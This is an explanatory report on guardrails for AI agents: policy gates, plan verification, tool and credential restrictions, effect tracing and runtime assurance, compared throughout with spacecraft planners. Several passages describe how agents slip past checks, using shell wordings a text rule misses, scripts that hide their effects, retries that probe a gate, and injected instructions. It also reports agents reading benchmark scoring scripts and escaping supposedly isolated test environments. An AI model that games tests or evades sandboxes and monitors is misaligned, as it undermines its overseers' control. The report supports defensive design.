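Robotics researchers apply similar methods to physical movement, where many rules concern time. They often write these rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measured quantities, such as "stay at least one metre from the stairs until the gate closes." The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that recent systems use such rules to mask or down-weight a robot model's candidate actions as it generates them, and that any guarantee covers only the constraint people encoded. *Specification-Aware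 Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) presents a milder method that changes the model's action probabilities only as much as needed to reach a chosen level of compliance.

Checking each movement separately can leave a robot stuck. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) defines a "safe dead end" as an action that passes the immediate safety check but leaves the robot's model with no chance of finishing the task safely. The paper's ideal formula resembles the one for text, but replaces *c* with a measure of the safe, successful futures that remain after an action. This measure is harder to estimate than *c* because the result of a movement depends on the robot's surroundings, while the result of adding a token to a text is known.

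Their method therefore uses an approximation. When an alarm flags the robot's next action, the software compares a few alternatives by the probability the model assigns them, their immediate safety, and whether they seem to leave a way to finish the task. In one selected episode, a robot had to find an apple. The unmodified model failed with a safety cost of 23, and a method that checked only immediate safety ended the episode early with a cost of 3. Nguyen and colleagues' method reached the apple with a cost of 11.

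Across six test settings, the method reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified model's. The robot still incurred some safety cost, so the result is weaker than the certainty a mask gives about a tool name. The method also can't correct a dead end that doesn't trigger the alarm.

For written robot plans, *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) separates the syntax of each step from rules about which actions may follow which, and estimates whether a partial plan can still satisfy both. With these constraints, the small open-weight model Llama 3 8B scored higher on a set of simulated household tasks than every model on the benchmark's leaderboard, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. GPT-4o and o1-preview are old models now, but they are generally far more capable than Llama 3 8B.

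### Checking the whole plan first

An agent can also write out its plan before it calls any tool, so that software can check all the steps together. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the plan in a small programming language, as a set of steps joined by conditions. The researchers formalize the policy beforehand, along with a contract for each tool that specifies what must be true before a call and what will be true after it.

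In one example, an airline cancels a reservation only if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours and has not flown any part of it. The model's plan looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago it was booked, and cancels if the answer is 24 hours or less. But it doesn't check whether the customer has flown any part of the trip. Soteria translates the plan into a form that Dafny, an automated program verifier, can analyse. Dafny tries to prove that on every path through the plan, each cancellation follows a successful check on the same reservation. The proof fails, so Soteria returns the violated rule to the model, which can revise its plan up to eight times.

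Soteria also verifies that every call meets its tool's contract and that the plan can't get stuck. It would reject a plan with one branch for bookings under 24 hours old and another for those over 24, because a booking exactly 24 hours old would match neither.

A language model then carries out the plan and may depart from it, so Soteria also checks each tool call against the rules just before the call runs. If the model tries to cancel before checking for flown flights, Soteria blocks the call. The model still has the plan, which shows the check as the next step. LeanGuard's hints served a similar purpose, but Soteria's next step is part of a plan that the verifier has already examined. If no plan passes every check within the retry limit, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the model about the rules it could not prove the plan follows.

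A stricter mode permits only the calls the plan lists next. If a customer asks to cancel one reservation and also look up another, the normal mode allows the harmless lookup, but the stricter mode blocks it because it isn't in the plan.

### What Soteria achieved

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks such as editing files. No run with Soteria broke an encoded rule. The best result from any other method, for one model on one benchmark, was 93% of tasks without a violation. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the four.

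| Tasks completed by Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail, counting runs that broke a rule | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| No guardrail, without breaking a rule | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| AgentSpec, without breaking a rule | 56.0% | 37.7% | 9.3% |
| Soteria, without breaking a rule | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria's agents completed more tasks than unguarded agents, even when the unguarded agents got credit for runs that broke a rule. On Toolathlon, the unguarded agent finished more tasks, 30.2% compared with 18.6% for Soteria's. Some Toolathlon rules require extra work, such as reading a file back after writing it. A gate that only blocks calls can't make an agent do that extra work later, but Soteria's verifier can reject a plan that omits it.

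Soteria's perfect compliance score, like LeanGuard's, measures compliance only with the encoded rules. The researchers corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the rules partly reflect the tasks in the test. Writing the initial rules took a few hours per benchmark, for sets of 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4 mini and an unverified plan, agents broke rules 13 times and completed 44% of tasks without a violation. Verifying the plans reduced violations to 10 and raised success to 46%. Adding reusable sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds raised success to 50%, but violations rose to 12. Adding the check before each call eliminated violations and raised success to 60%. The final check therefore provided most of the protection, much as SCL, the executive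 on EO-1, caught violations that CASPER's plans had not prevented. The researchers did not test the final check without a plan, so the experiment doesn't show how much the plan helped agents recover from a blocked call.

Sub-plans did make verification much easier. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without.

Soteria raised the average cost per airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80, because it writes a new plan after each message from the customer. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

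### Compared with a flight planner

A mask checks only whether the text can still become valid. It can guarantee that a refund call is well formed, but it doesn't predict how the refund would change the customer's balance. CASPER did make predictions of this kind on EO-1, about power and recorder space.

Soteria is closer to a planner because its tool contracts describe effects, as CASPER's domain model did. CASPER worked from one predicted timeline, while Soteria checks every branch of a plan in advance, for any result the contracts allow. But Soteria's plans mainly describe order and conditions. They don't schedule activities on a clock or divide limited power among simultaneous activities, and they can't loop back to an earlier step.

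Both kinds of check fail if the description of the world is wrong. When a tool returns a result that its contract rules out, Soteria stops the run because its proofs no longer apply. A spacecraft usually can't just stop, so CASPER updated its predictions and replanned instead.

Some flight planners, such as Perseverance's scheduler, don't reconsider their choices, so an early choice can rule out a better schedule, just as an early token can rule out a better output from a masked model. But the scheduler can leave out an activity that doesn't fit, whereas a masked model has to produce a permitted token at every step, even if it assigned all of them a low probability.

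## Can limiting an agent's tools bound what it can do?

Policy gates and masks act on what the model proposes. A developer can also limit what any proposal could affect by withholding tools, restricting the agent's login permissions or running it in an isolated environment. Spacecraft software has always worked within similar limits, because it can act only through commands that engineers built into the vehicle.

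### What each restriction guarantees

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the open issues in one repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and track bugs. This takes two tools that only read from that repository. But *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that if the user logs in with a broad "classic" access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access.

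Agents don't reliably avoid using the extra powers. The same paper cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool the agent can see as part of its standing authority, and argues for granting high-risk tools only when the task needs them and the agent has authorization.

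Developers have six main ways to reduce that authority:

| Restriction | In the GitHub example | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | Only the two reading tools | The agent can't call any other tool | Anything the listed tools can do |
| Typed tool with bounded arguments | The tool accepts only this repository's name | Each call stays within the declared range | Harm within the range, and bugs in the tool |
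| Narrow credential | A token for one repository | GitHub refuses requests for the others | Other tokens the agent can find |
| Read-only access | A token that can't write | The repository stays unchanged | Leaks of what the agent reads |
| File and network isolation | One folder and one web address | Programs can't reach other files or addresses | Misuse of that folder and address |
| Spending limit | $5 for the whole task | The task can't cost more than $5 | What the money buys |

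A restriction is harder to get around when it is enforced close to the resource. If an allowlist includes a shell, which runs any command the agent types, the agent can use it to contact GitHub without the missing tools. The narrow token still works because GitHub itself refuses the request. Similarly, a prepaid account with $5 in it can't pay out $6, whereas the shop's running total of spending could reset with a new session.

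*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds limits on what a tool returns, such as removing sensitive fields before the model reads them. It also adds limits on delegation, so that a sub-agent never receives more authority than its part of the job requires.

Someone also has to choose the tools for each task. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) derive a list of allowed tools only from the user's original request, which they trust, because anything the agent reads later might contain hidden instructions. Their software then checks each tool call against the list and further rules.

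### Listed commands on a single path

EO-1's planner and executive worked from a complete list of what they could do. Tran and colleagues write that the models contained the commands for each subsystem, along with each command's requirements and effects. All commands from the planner and executive went through the switchable bridge, which accepted a specified set of messages.

A catalogue of typed tools comes close to this. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) built one for a simulated software company, with 60 tools for tasks such as reading a chat channel, creating a bug report or deleting a shared file. A reviewer can go through all 60 and ask what damage each could do, much as subsystem experts did with EO-1's commands. If every call passes through one gateway, staff can also block all the tools by closing it.

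Giving an agent a shell makes it hard to limit what the agent can do by limiting its tools. The catalogue lists the shell as a single tool, but its one argument can be any program. That program may contact a service nobody listed, or start another program that keeps running after the tool call ends. Closing the gateway that handles tool calls would prevent new calls without stopping the program that is already running.

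Browsers cause a similar problem because a click at a certain point on the screen might open a menu or approve a payment, depending on the page. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that rules for individual tools suit tools with well-defined meanings, and that many agents that operate a computer, browser or phone don't fit this design. Even a typed tool with a narrow-sounding name, such as `run_tests`, can have this problem, because it runs whatever code is in the repository, including code the agent has just written.

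### Why the number of possibilities matters less than it seems

An agent with a shell has far more possible actions than a spacecraft, and it is tempting to stop the comparison there. But EO-1's engineers couldn't test everything either, since even a simplified count gave 2³⁶ combinations. A typed catalogue also grows out of reach quickly. Ten calls chosen from 60 tools can come in

60¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷

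different sequences, before anyone has filled in a single argument.

Engineers can still prove things about all of these sequences if they know what each action does. Suppose a rule holds at the start, and software permits an action only if the rule would still hold afterward. Then the rule holds after any number of permitted actions. On EO-1, SCL had data on how many files a recording would add, so it could keep the recorder within its 63-file limit without anyone listing the possible sequences of recordings.

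Nobody has written down *f* for a shell command. Suppose an agent's only permitted action is to run `update.sh`, a script no one has read. This is the smallest possible action space, yet nobody can tell which rules the script will break. The shop's refund tool, by contrast, accepts 10,001 amounts between $0 and $100, and a single line of Cedar covers them all.

The spacecraft engineers' descriptions were not perfect. Cichy and colleagues note that many spacecraft components are one of a kind, which makes their behaviour hard to characterise, and EO-1's model was wrong about when its X-band transceiver gave valid readings. But that error was in one entry of the model, where the engineers found and removed it, whereas a shell has no list of effects to check for mistakes.

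### One inventory, copied several ways

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this means for someone writing rules. A company keeps an inventory of its servers in `data/servers.csv`. An agent may read the file but must not send it to GitHub. It may send GitHub a harmless status report, `scratch/report.txt`. The agent uploads the report, overwrites it with the inventory, and uploads `scratch/report.txt` again. The two upload commands are identical, but the second is unacceptable because it sends the inventory to GitHub.

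A list of permitted files and addresses can't distinguish between the two uploads. The researchers wrote one such list in Cedar and another in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, and each list allows both uploads.

Dogwood, which can refer to earlier calls, works better if the agent has typed tools for writing and copying, because each copy then leaves a record of its source and destination. The rule forbids uploading a file if the agent copied the inventory to that file's path within the last 24 hours and has not rewritten the file since.

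If the agent has only a shell, each record is a string of text. Dogwood can match an earlier command by its exact wording or by a wildcard for the whole field, so the rule has to name the forbidden copy word for word:

`cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt`

The agent could do the same thing with a different command:

`cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt`

The rule doesn't match this, so the upload goes ahead. The agent need not be trying to evade anything, since programmers use both forms.

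Typed tools don't solve the whole problem. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the typed rule misses it. The shop's developers would need another rule for two copies, and another for three. With *m* tools that can copy data, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

patterns. For four such tools and three copies that is 4 + 16 + 64 = 84, and a fourth copy escapes them all. The author of a typed rule can at least write the longer patterns. Over shell text, Dogwood can't express even the two-copy rule, because it has no way to pull the temporary file's name out of the earlier command.

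Sistla and colleagues' own system, Tether, attaches a label to each file instead. The labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and a copy takes the higher of two labels:

*L*(copy) = max(*L*(source), *L*(destination folder))

One rule then denies any upload of a file whose label is above Public.

| What the agent did before uploading | Rule over typed tools | Rule over shell text | Tether |
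|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the inventory over the report | Deny | Deny if the wording matches | Deny |
| Copied it through a temporary file | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Copied it over the report more than 24 hours ago | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Copied a public template | Allow | Allow | Allow |

A broader Dogwood rule could forbid uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory. It would catch a chain of any length, but it would also block the harmless template in the last row.

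Strands Box, AWS's sandbox, partly solves this problem by recording which files its built-in commands read and write, so it would detect the `cat` version. It doesn't record this for other programs, such as `tar`, which bundles files together. Its rules also still need a separate pattern for each length of chain.

### Why the text of a program is not enough

A better text checker would catch more wordings, and many commands are easy to analyse, but no checker can be right about every program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone adds a line that uploads the inventory to the end of a program that never uploads anything itself. The combined program uploads the inventory only if the original program stops. A checker that could always predict whether the upload happens would therefore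 solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable.

Even a simple command can be hard to check. For example, `python report.py` contains none of the instructions in `report.py`. The script may also read a file name from another file or download its next step from the internet, so its effects can depend on data the checker hasn't seen. A checker can reject every command it can't analyse, but it will then block much ordinary programming.

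A language model can also check commands, and it can infer what a command is probably for. Sistla and colleagues tested one such checker, Auto Mode in Anthropic's Claude Code, which approves or blocks each command. It caught most attacks but missed those hidden inside scripts, where the command line didn't show what the script would do.

### Checking effects before they become permanent

Tether runs a command in a disposable layer over the file system and observes its effects rather than predicting them. It traces the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write data or use the network, and holds outgoing web requests in a proxy. Tether translates what it observed into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the file changes and sends the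 requests. Otherwise it discards both.

This restores much of what the spacecraft engineers had. Linux has many ways to copy a file, but Tether's policy needs to describe copying only once. With *f* defined for 11 actions, Sistla and colleagues could prove statements about runs of any length. For example, if a run starts without secret data in the agent's context, permitted actions can't add any. EO-1's engineers had no equivalent of the disposable layer in flight. They could rehearse a manoeuvre in a simulator on the ground, but the satellite couldn't turn and then undo the turn if the result looked dangerous.

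The proof covers the 11 actions, so it depends on Tether translating system calls correctly, which the first versions didn't always do. When the researchers had another agent attack the system in a small test environment, 40% of its attempts succeeded. They fixed the gaps, including one in how Tether handled file links, and the rate fell to zero by the third version.

The main test replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Every run contained an ordinary task, and some also contained a hidden harmful one.

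| Checker | Harmful runs blocked, out of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, out of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could model every action, because the researchers excluded the others. They also refined the policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs, so mistakes of both kinds might be more common in a new workplace.

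Real attacks are rare, so even 4.7% over-blocking would produce many false alarms for each attack. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each harmful one. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved changes to protected system files that the task had not asked for, and seven involved outside addresses that the task had not declared. A person would probably want to know about some of these, and the researchers suggest asking the user instead of refusing. The other 17 came from reading secret or sensitive files. When an agent searches a whole disk for a word, the search program opens every file, including secret ones. Tether cannot detect whether the agent used their contents, so it treats them as used and restricts what the agent does next.

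Tether doesn't track programs that continue in the background or data that passes through a database, although a stricter policy can block both. It can read encrypted web traffic only for the imitation services in the test. It also can't monitor what a real service does with a request after receiving it, so the developer still needs a credential with narrow permissions on that service.

A complete record of effects also doesn't show whether they are harmful. Suppose a user asks an agent to improve a payment program, and the agent adds a line that sends a fraction of each payment to a stranger. The agent was allowed to edit that file, and the edit breaks no rule about labels or paths. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgment about content, which no formal monitor of this kind can make.

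### When isolation has a gap

File and network isolation can limit a program without anyone knowing what the program will do, provided it can't get out. But a developer can be mistaken about where the boundary is. For example, a folder may contain a link to a file elsewhere on the disk, and a check that looks only at the path's text would approve that file. The test software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by working out where each path leads before approving it.

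While preparing their experiment, Mak and colleagues found that some agents with a shell took answers from the benchmark's scoring scripts, which were in a public repository, or read the files behind the simulated co-workers instead of talking to them. The researchers then blocked access to the repository and encrypted the files.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed more serious cases, in which agents had reached real organizations' systems during security tests that the companies had intended to keep isolated. OpenAI published a technical report on its case in August. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's cases arose in misconfigured evaluations.

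The developers in these cases thought a boundary was in force when it wasn't. On EO-1, the bridge's status reports guarded against this kind of mistake. A developer can likewise test a sandbox from the inside before an agent starts, and record the sandbox's traffic from a machine the agent can't reach. Narrow credentials also help, because an agent that escapes its sandbox with a read-only token for one repository can do less than one with its owner's full access.

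### The cost of a smaller action space

If a shell is the problem, a developer can leave it out. The agent then has only typed tools, and its situation is much closer to that of EO-1's software. The shop's refund agent loses almost nothing without a shell because its job consists of a few known operations, but an agent doing general office work would lose more.

Mak and colleagues measured the drawbacks of limiting an agent's tools, using two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The agents did 174 tasks at the simulated software company and 480 in banking, consulting and corporate law. Some agents had only typed tools. Others could write short programs that combined the same tools but could not act in any other way, and others had only a shell.

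| Average score | Typed tools | Programs over typed tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| Software company, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% |
| Professional work, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| Professional work, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% |

Without the shell, agents scored about a third lower on the software-company tasks and between a tenth and a sixth lower on the professional work. The drop was largest in software engineering and smallest in corporate law, where agents scored about the same with every interface. Typed tools were also more expensive. Opus 4.8 cost an average of $1.20 per software-company task with typed tools and $0.37 with the shell, partly because one shell command can combine several steps.

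Some of this loss may come from the particular catalogue. Mak and colleagues wrote the 60 tools for the software company to cover the services the tasks needed, but not everything a shell could reach. Adding tools might reduce the loss, but each would need a description of its effects, and the catalogue would become harder to review.

An agent with both typed tools and a shell scored no higher than one with only a shell. Adding typed tools wouldn't improve safety either, because the agent could still do everything the shell allows.

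In Fan and colleagues' study of coding agents, ready-made tools improved results for models that were weak at using a shell, while models that were good at it worked well with the shell alone and at a much lower cost. But the set of ready-made tools included a shell, so the study measured how much the tools helped and offers little evidence about what an agent would lose if its tools were actually restricted.

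Read-only access can limit legitimate work even more. In LeanGuard's DTap tests, agents that couldn't change data failed most of their legitimate tasks. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed plans and lists work poorly for long tasks because an agent often learns what it needs only partway through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that researchers measure false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed way to do so.

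Mak and colleagues conclude that a shell is the better choice where developers can isolate it, and that a fixed catalogue of tools is better where security or compliance rules require one. The advice is sensible, but much office work takes place in email, shared files and other people's systems. An agent that does this work needs access outside its sandbox, and the rules have to cover what it does there.

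EO-1's engineers had an easier choice because ground staff had already been running the satellite with the commands that CASPER and SCL could use. Restricting the software to those commands therefore didn't prevent it from doing its job.

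## What changes when the plan comes from a learned model?

CASPER, the planner on EO-1, chose among the satellite's commands by searching a domain model that people had written. A language model's choice would depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, the text and images it receives for the task. Engineers could restrict both planners to the same actions, but it would be much harder to work out why the language model had picked one.

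### Tracing a plan to its source

Suppose CASPER deletes an observation because running it at the same time as another would draw too much power. The planner has a record of the conflict, including the activities, the resource and the times. An engineer can look up each wattage in the domain model and correct it if it is wrong. A language model that left out the same observation could also generate an explanation, and it might be right, but nothing ensures that it describes the computation behind the plan. A policy gate doesn't solve this problem, because it can identify the rule that a proposal broke but has no record of why the model made the proposal.

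Engineers can predict what CASPER will do by running a copy on the ground with the same model, goals and starting state. They can also test a language model on a task beforehand, but more details of the input can affect the result, including the wording and position of an instruction. Rewording the comment beside a 63-file limit in a domain model doesn't change how the limit works.

Running the same request twice may also produce two different plans, because software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Developers can make it always pick the most probable token. Even then, small rounding differences between runs on shared hardware can occasionally change a token, and everything after it may change too. A planner's output can also vary if its search makes random choices or stops when time runs out, so engineers have to record those details to reproduce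 a plan.

Updates to a learned model are harder to review. EO-1's engineers fixed the X-band radio problem by deleting one constraint, so they could state exactly what the planner's new model allowed that the old one hadn't. Retraining a language model changes many weights at once and produces no list of altered rules. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews large pretrained models for space robots. It recommends that, before release, engineers evaluate updated weights separately and run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that what worked still works. Perseverance's engineers also repeated many tests when the flight software changed, but a planner gives engineers a better idea of where to look.

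Text from outside can also steer a language model, because the model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of tokens. A sentence in a supplier's document can act as an order to email confidential files. A planner such as CASPER receives data in fields with fixed meanings. If EO-1's image software mistook a bright cloud for lava, it could send CASPER a needless goal to photograph the place again, but no picture could remove the 19-minute limit on Hyperion.

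Even when engineers can inspect a planner's model, they can't easily foresee every plan. Each of CASPER's repairs changed the plan that the next repair worked on, and one repair left the satellite in a state that led to the loss of 11 images. Perseverance's planner is useful partly because staff can't know its exact timetable in advance. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that the rover has spent much less time idle since the planner took over. The planner's model can also be wrong, as the radio constraint was. But when a planner does something unexpected, engineers can usually trace the cause afterward to a particular entry in its model or a search rule.

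### A hundred unsafe proposals

An agent whose tool call is refused can try again, and an imperfect gate has to catch every attempt. Suppose a gate misses 1% of unsafe proposals, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* unsafe proposals gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a gate independently misses 1% of unsafe proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10% for 10 proposals and about 63% for 100. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 unsafe proposals, the gate could miss only about one in 10,000.

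The 63% figure assumes that the gate's misses are independent, which may be a poor assumption. Misses often have a common cause, such as a style of command that the gate fails to recognize. In that case, an agent that repeats a recognized command 100 times will never get through, while one that uses the unrecognized style will get through every time. If the agent changes its approach after each refusal, the risk could be higher than 63%. Feedback like LeanGuard's helps agents correct legitimate calls, but it could also help an agent that is following a hidden instruction find a version of its call that passes.

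A correct deterministic rule gives the same result each time an agent repeats a request. If a gate denies amounts above $100, it denies the hundredth request for $120 as it did the first. In LeanGuard's tests, agents often retried denied calls, and none that broke an encoded rule got through.

Repeated attempts expose gaps in a rule's coverage. Gunndu's "http" check, for example, would refuse a blocked address however often the agent repeated it, but would miss the same address written another way. CASPER could also repeat a bad proposal if its model lacked the relevant rule, but it could build plans only from the activities and repair methods that engineers had given it. A language model with a shell has many more ways to vary a proposal, so it is likely to try more of the cases that the rule's author forgot.

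### Guards that work with any controller

A guard that checks every consequential action before it takes effect does not need to model the action's source. EO-1's fault protection worked this way, treating commands from the onboard software like commands from Earth, and it could have treated commands from a language model the same way. On this view, engineers can concentrate on the guard without explaining how the generator works.

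Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this design for learned components, and control engineers call it runtime assurance. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues (2025) describe its use in STARS, a US Air Force Research Laboratory programme on neural networks that manoeuvre satellites close to one another. Their guard works whether the controller is a neural network, conventional software or a person. They describe a spacecraft's ordinary safe mode as a rudimentary form of runtime assurance, and they wanted a guard that could keep the satellite safe without abandoning the mission.

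Let *x* be the state of the satellites, including their positions and speeds. Each safety rule *i* becomes a function *h*ᵢ(*x*) that is zero or positive when the rule holds. For example, if two satellites must stay at least 50 metres apart, *h* could be the distance between them minus 50. The safe set contains every state in which all the functions are zero or positive.

A switching guard uses the Simplex architecture. It predicts where the requested command would take the satellite and hands control to a verified backup controller if the path would leave the safe set.

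The other common design, an optimization guard, changes the command as little as possible. It looks for the command *u* closest to the requested one that also satisfies, for every rule,

(rate of change of *h*ᵢ) + α(*h*ᵢ) ≥ 0

where α is a function that grows with *h*ᵢ and is zero when *h*ᵢ is zero. This condition limits how fast a safety margin can shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin runs out. Suppose for simplicity that the controller sets the closing speed directly, and that α(*h*) is 0.01*h* per second. At a distance of 150 metres the margin is 100 metres, so the satellites may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 60 metres they may approach at only 0.1, and at 50 metres they may not approach at all. If the neural network requests 0.5 metres per second at 60 metres, the guard reduces it to 0.1. A switching guard would instead hand over to the backup controller, which might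 back away.

Hobbs and colleagues enforced 14 constraints at once, on matters such as collisions, battery charge, temperature and pointing sensors at the sun. Some rules, such as a limit on total fuel use, did not fit the optimization method, so the team added a switching guard for them. They tested the system in a simulated hypothetical mission and also built a laboratory where small drones imitate satellites.

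With researchers at Stanford, the team also verified a neural network directly. They proved that a satellite steered by the network in two dimensions would always dock from anywhere in a bounded region and would never hit the other satellite too fast. They report that such proofs are so far limited to systems with few inputs and actions and fairly simple motion. A language model is far larger, so for now a guard is more practical.

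Including a guard in training can also make the controller worse. In one of the programme's experiments, networks that were trained with a guard, and not penalised when it intervened, came to depend on it in risky situations because training gave them little incentive to learn the safe behaviour. If engineers later switched off the guard or changed one of its limits, the network could therefore behave worse than one trained without it.

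### Shields on a simulated satellite

A shield is a form of runtime assurance for a controller that picks from a list of actions. The clearest figures for satellites come from Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, in *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*. They used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks to run a simulated imaging satellite. In this method, a network tries actions and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. At each step the network could photograph one of the next 32 targets, send data down, charge the battery, or slow the reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite. A run ended in failure if the battery ran out or a wheel spun too fast.

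The researchers trained the networks on runs of three orbits, then tested them for 90 orbits, or roughly six days, with and without a shield. The shield checked the satellite every 60 seconds, even during a task, and substituted a safer action if necessary.

| How the network trained | Survived 90 orbits without a shield | Survived with a shield | Actions the shield changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 49.8% | 99.67–100% | about 1.5–6% |
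| Stronger outside forces on the satellite | 76.67% | 100% | under 4% |
| No need to conserve power or control wheel speed | 0% | 99.5–100% | about 27–38% |

The ranges cover four versions of the shield. One used rules of thumb written by experts. While the satellite was in sunlight, for instance, it had to charge whenever its battery fell below

energy needed for the next eclipse + reserve − energy expected from passive charging before the eclipse

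If the eclipse will use 40% of the battery, the reserve is 25%, and passive charging will add 20% before the eclipse, the threshold is 45%. The formula assumes a fixed rate of passive charging, although in the simulation the rate depends on the angle between the solar panels and the sun. The researchers expected this shield to fail in cases its designers hadn't considered, and a few satellites did fail under it.

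They computed the other three shields from a simplified model of the battery and wheels, with probabilities estimated from simulations. One allowed an action only if the next state would be safe. Another also required a safe action to be available from that state, and the third required the estimated probability of staying safe to exceed a threshold. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub write that these shields give mathematical guarantees, but a fraction of a percent of the satellites failed under two of them. The guarantees apply to the simplified model, which did not always match the simulated satellite's behavior.

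The shields reduced the satellites' useful work only slightly. A shielded satellite earned less reward per orbit than an unshielded one, but more in total because it lasted longer. It also earned about as much as the unshielded satellites that survived all 90 orbits.

The third network was the hardest test of a shield that doesn't take its controller into account. Without a shield, it photographed and transmitted until the satellite failed, after 2.38 orbits on average. With one, the satellite almost always survived, so the shield did not need a cautious controller. But the shield did not make the network plan well, and when there were many targets, this network earned less than the other two. It charged only when the shield forced it to, which could happen just as the satellite passed over a cluster of targets.

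### The model a guard still needs

A guard needs a model of the world, even if it has no model of the controller. The satellite shields needed the battery charge, the wheel speeds and an estimate of how each action would change them. A separation rule needs the other satellite's position and the laws of motion. Wang and colleagues point out that errors in the software for detecting whether an action succeeded can mislead later planning, as a false failure record did on EO-1.

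The guard also needs a safe action to replace the one it blocks. For a satellite, charging the battery is usually a good alternative, but most guardrails for language models can only refuse. Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing can itself be dangerous. In their driving simulation, a language model steers a car that is moving at 10 metres per second and may be 10 metres from an obstacle. If the guard only blocks a bad steering command, the car could hit the obstacle a second later.

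Their alternative measures how close the agent would come to failure if it acted as safely as possible from now on:

*V*(*s*) = the largest achievable value of [the smallest future margin]

where *s* is the current state and the margin is the distance from failure. For a shopping agent, the margin might be the user's bank balance minus a month's living costs. If *V* is negative, the agent can't avoid failure whatever it does next, so the guard has to intervene before then.

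Suppose the user has $1,300, needs to keep $1,000 and expects no income for three months. The agent proposes a contract that costs nothing today and $150 in each of those months, with no way to cancel. A rule that checks only today's balance would allow the contract, because the margin above $1,000 is still $300, but a guard that predicts the payments would block it, because the margin will fall to −$150.

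That calculation is easy because a balance changes by simple arithmetic. For situations where outcomes are harder to calculate, Pandya and colleagues train a small language model as the guard. It learns from simulated outcomes to predict failures and propose safer actions, and it can protect several different agents without access to their weights. They report that it prevented collisions in simulated driving and overspending in simulated shopping without harming the agents' performance.

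This makes the guard usable in more settings, but it loses the main advantage of runtime assurance, which is that engineers can verify the overriding component. A learned guard may miss some dangers, so repeated attempts become a problem again. The case for ignoring the generator is therefore weaker when only another learned model can estimate an action's effects.

### Language models in spacecraft planning

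A space mission can confine a language model to interpreting the operator's request. Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026) do this in *OrbitTAMP* for satellites that manoeuvre near one another. An operator might ask a satellite to approach a target slowly from behind, circle it for two orbits and then move off to a distance of 50 metres. This request leaves out much of what a trajectory needs, such as how long the approach should take.

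The language model fills in a form with what the operator stated and leaves the other entries blank. Conventional software then searches a graph of permitted behaviours for sequences that match the form, and chooses the missing durations and waypoints. Finally, an optimizer calculates a trajectory and checks it against the laws of motion and the safety constraints.

In a test on 300 generated commands, the system recovered the stated request exactly 98% of the time with leading language models, considerably more often than when a model generated the full specification directly. A much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, improved from 75% to 88% when it could revise its answers after a verifier checked them.

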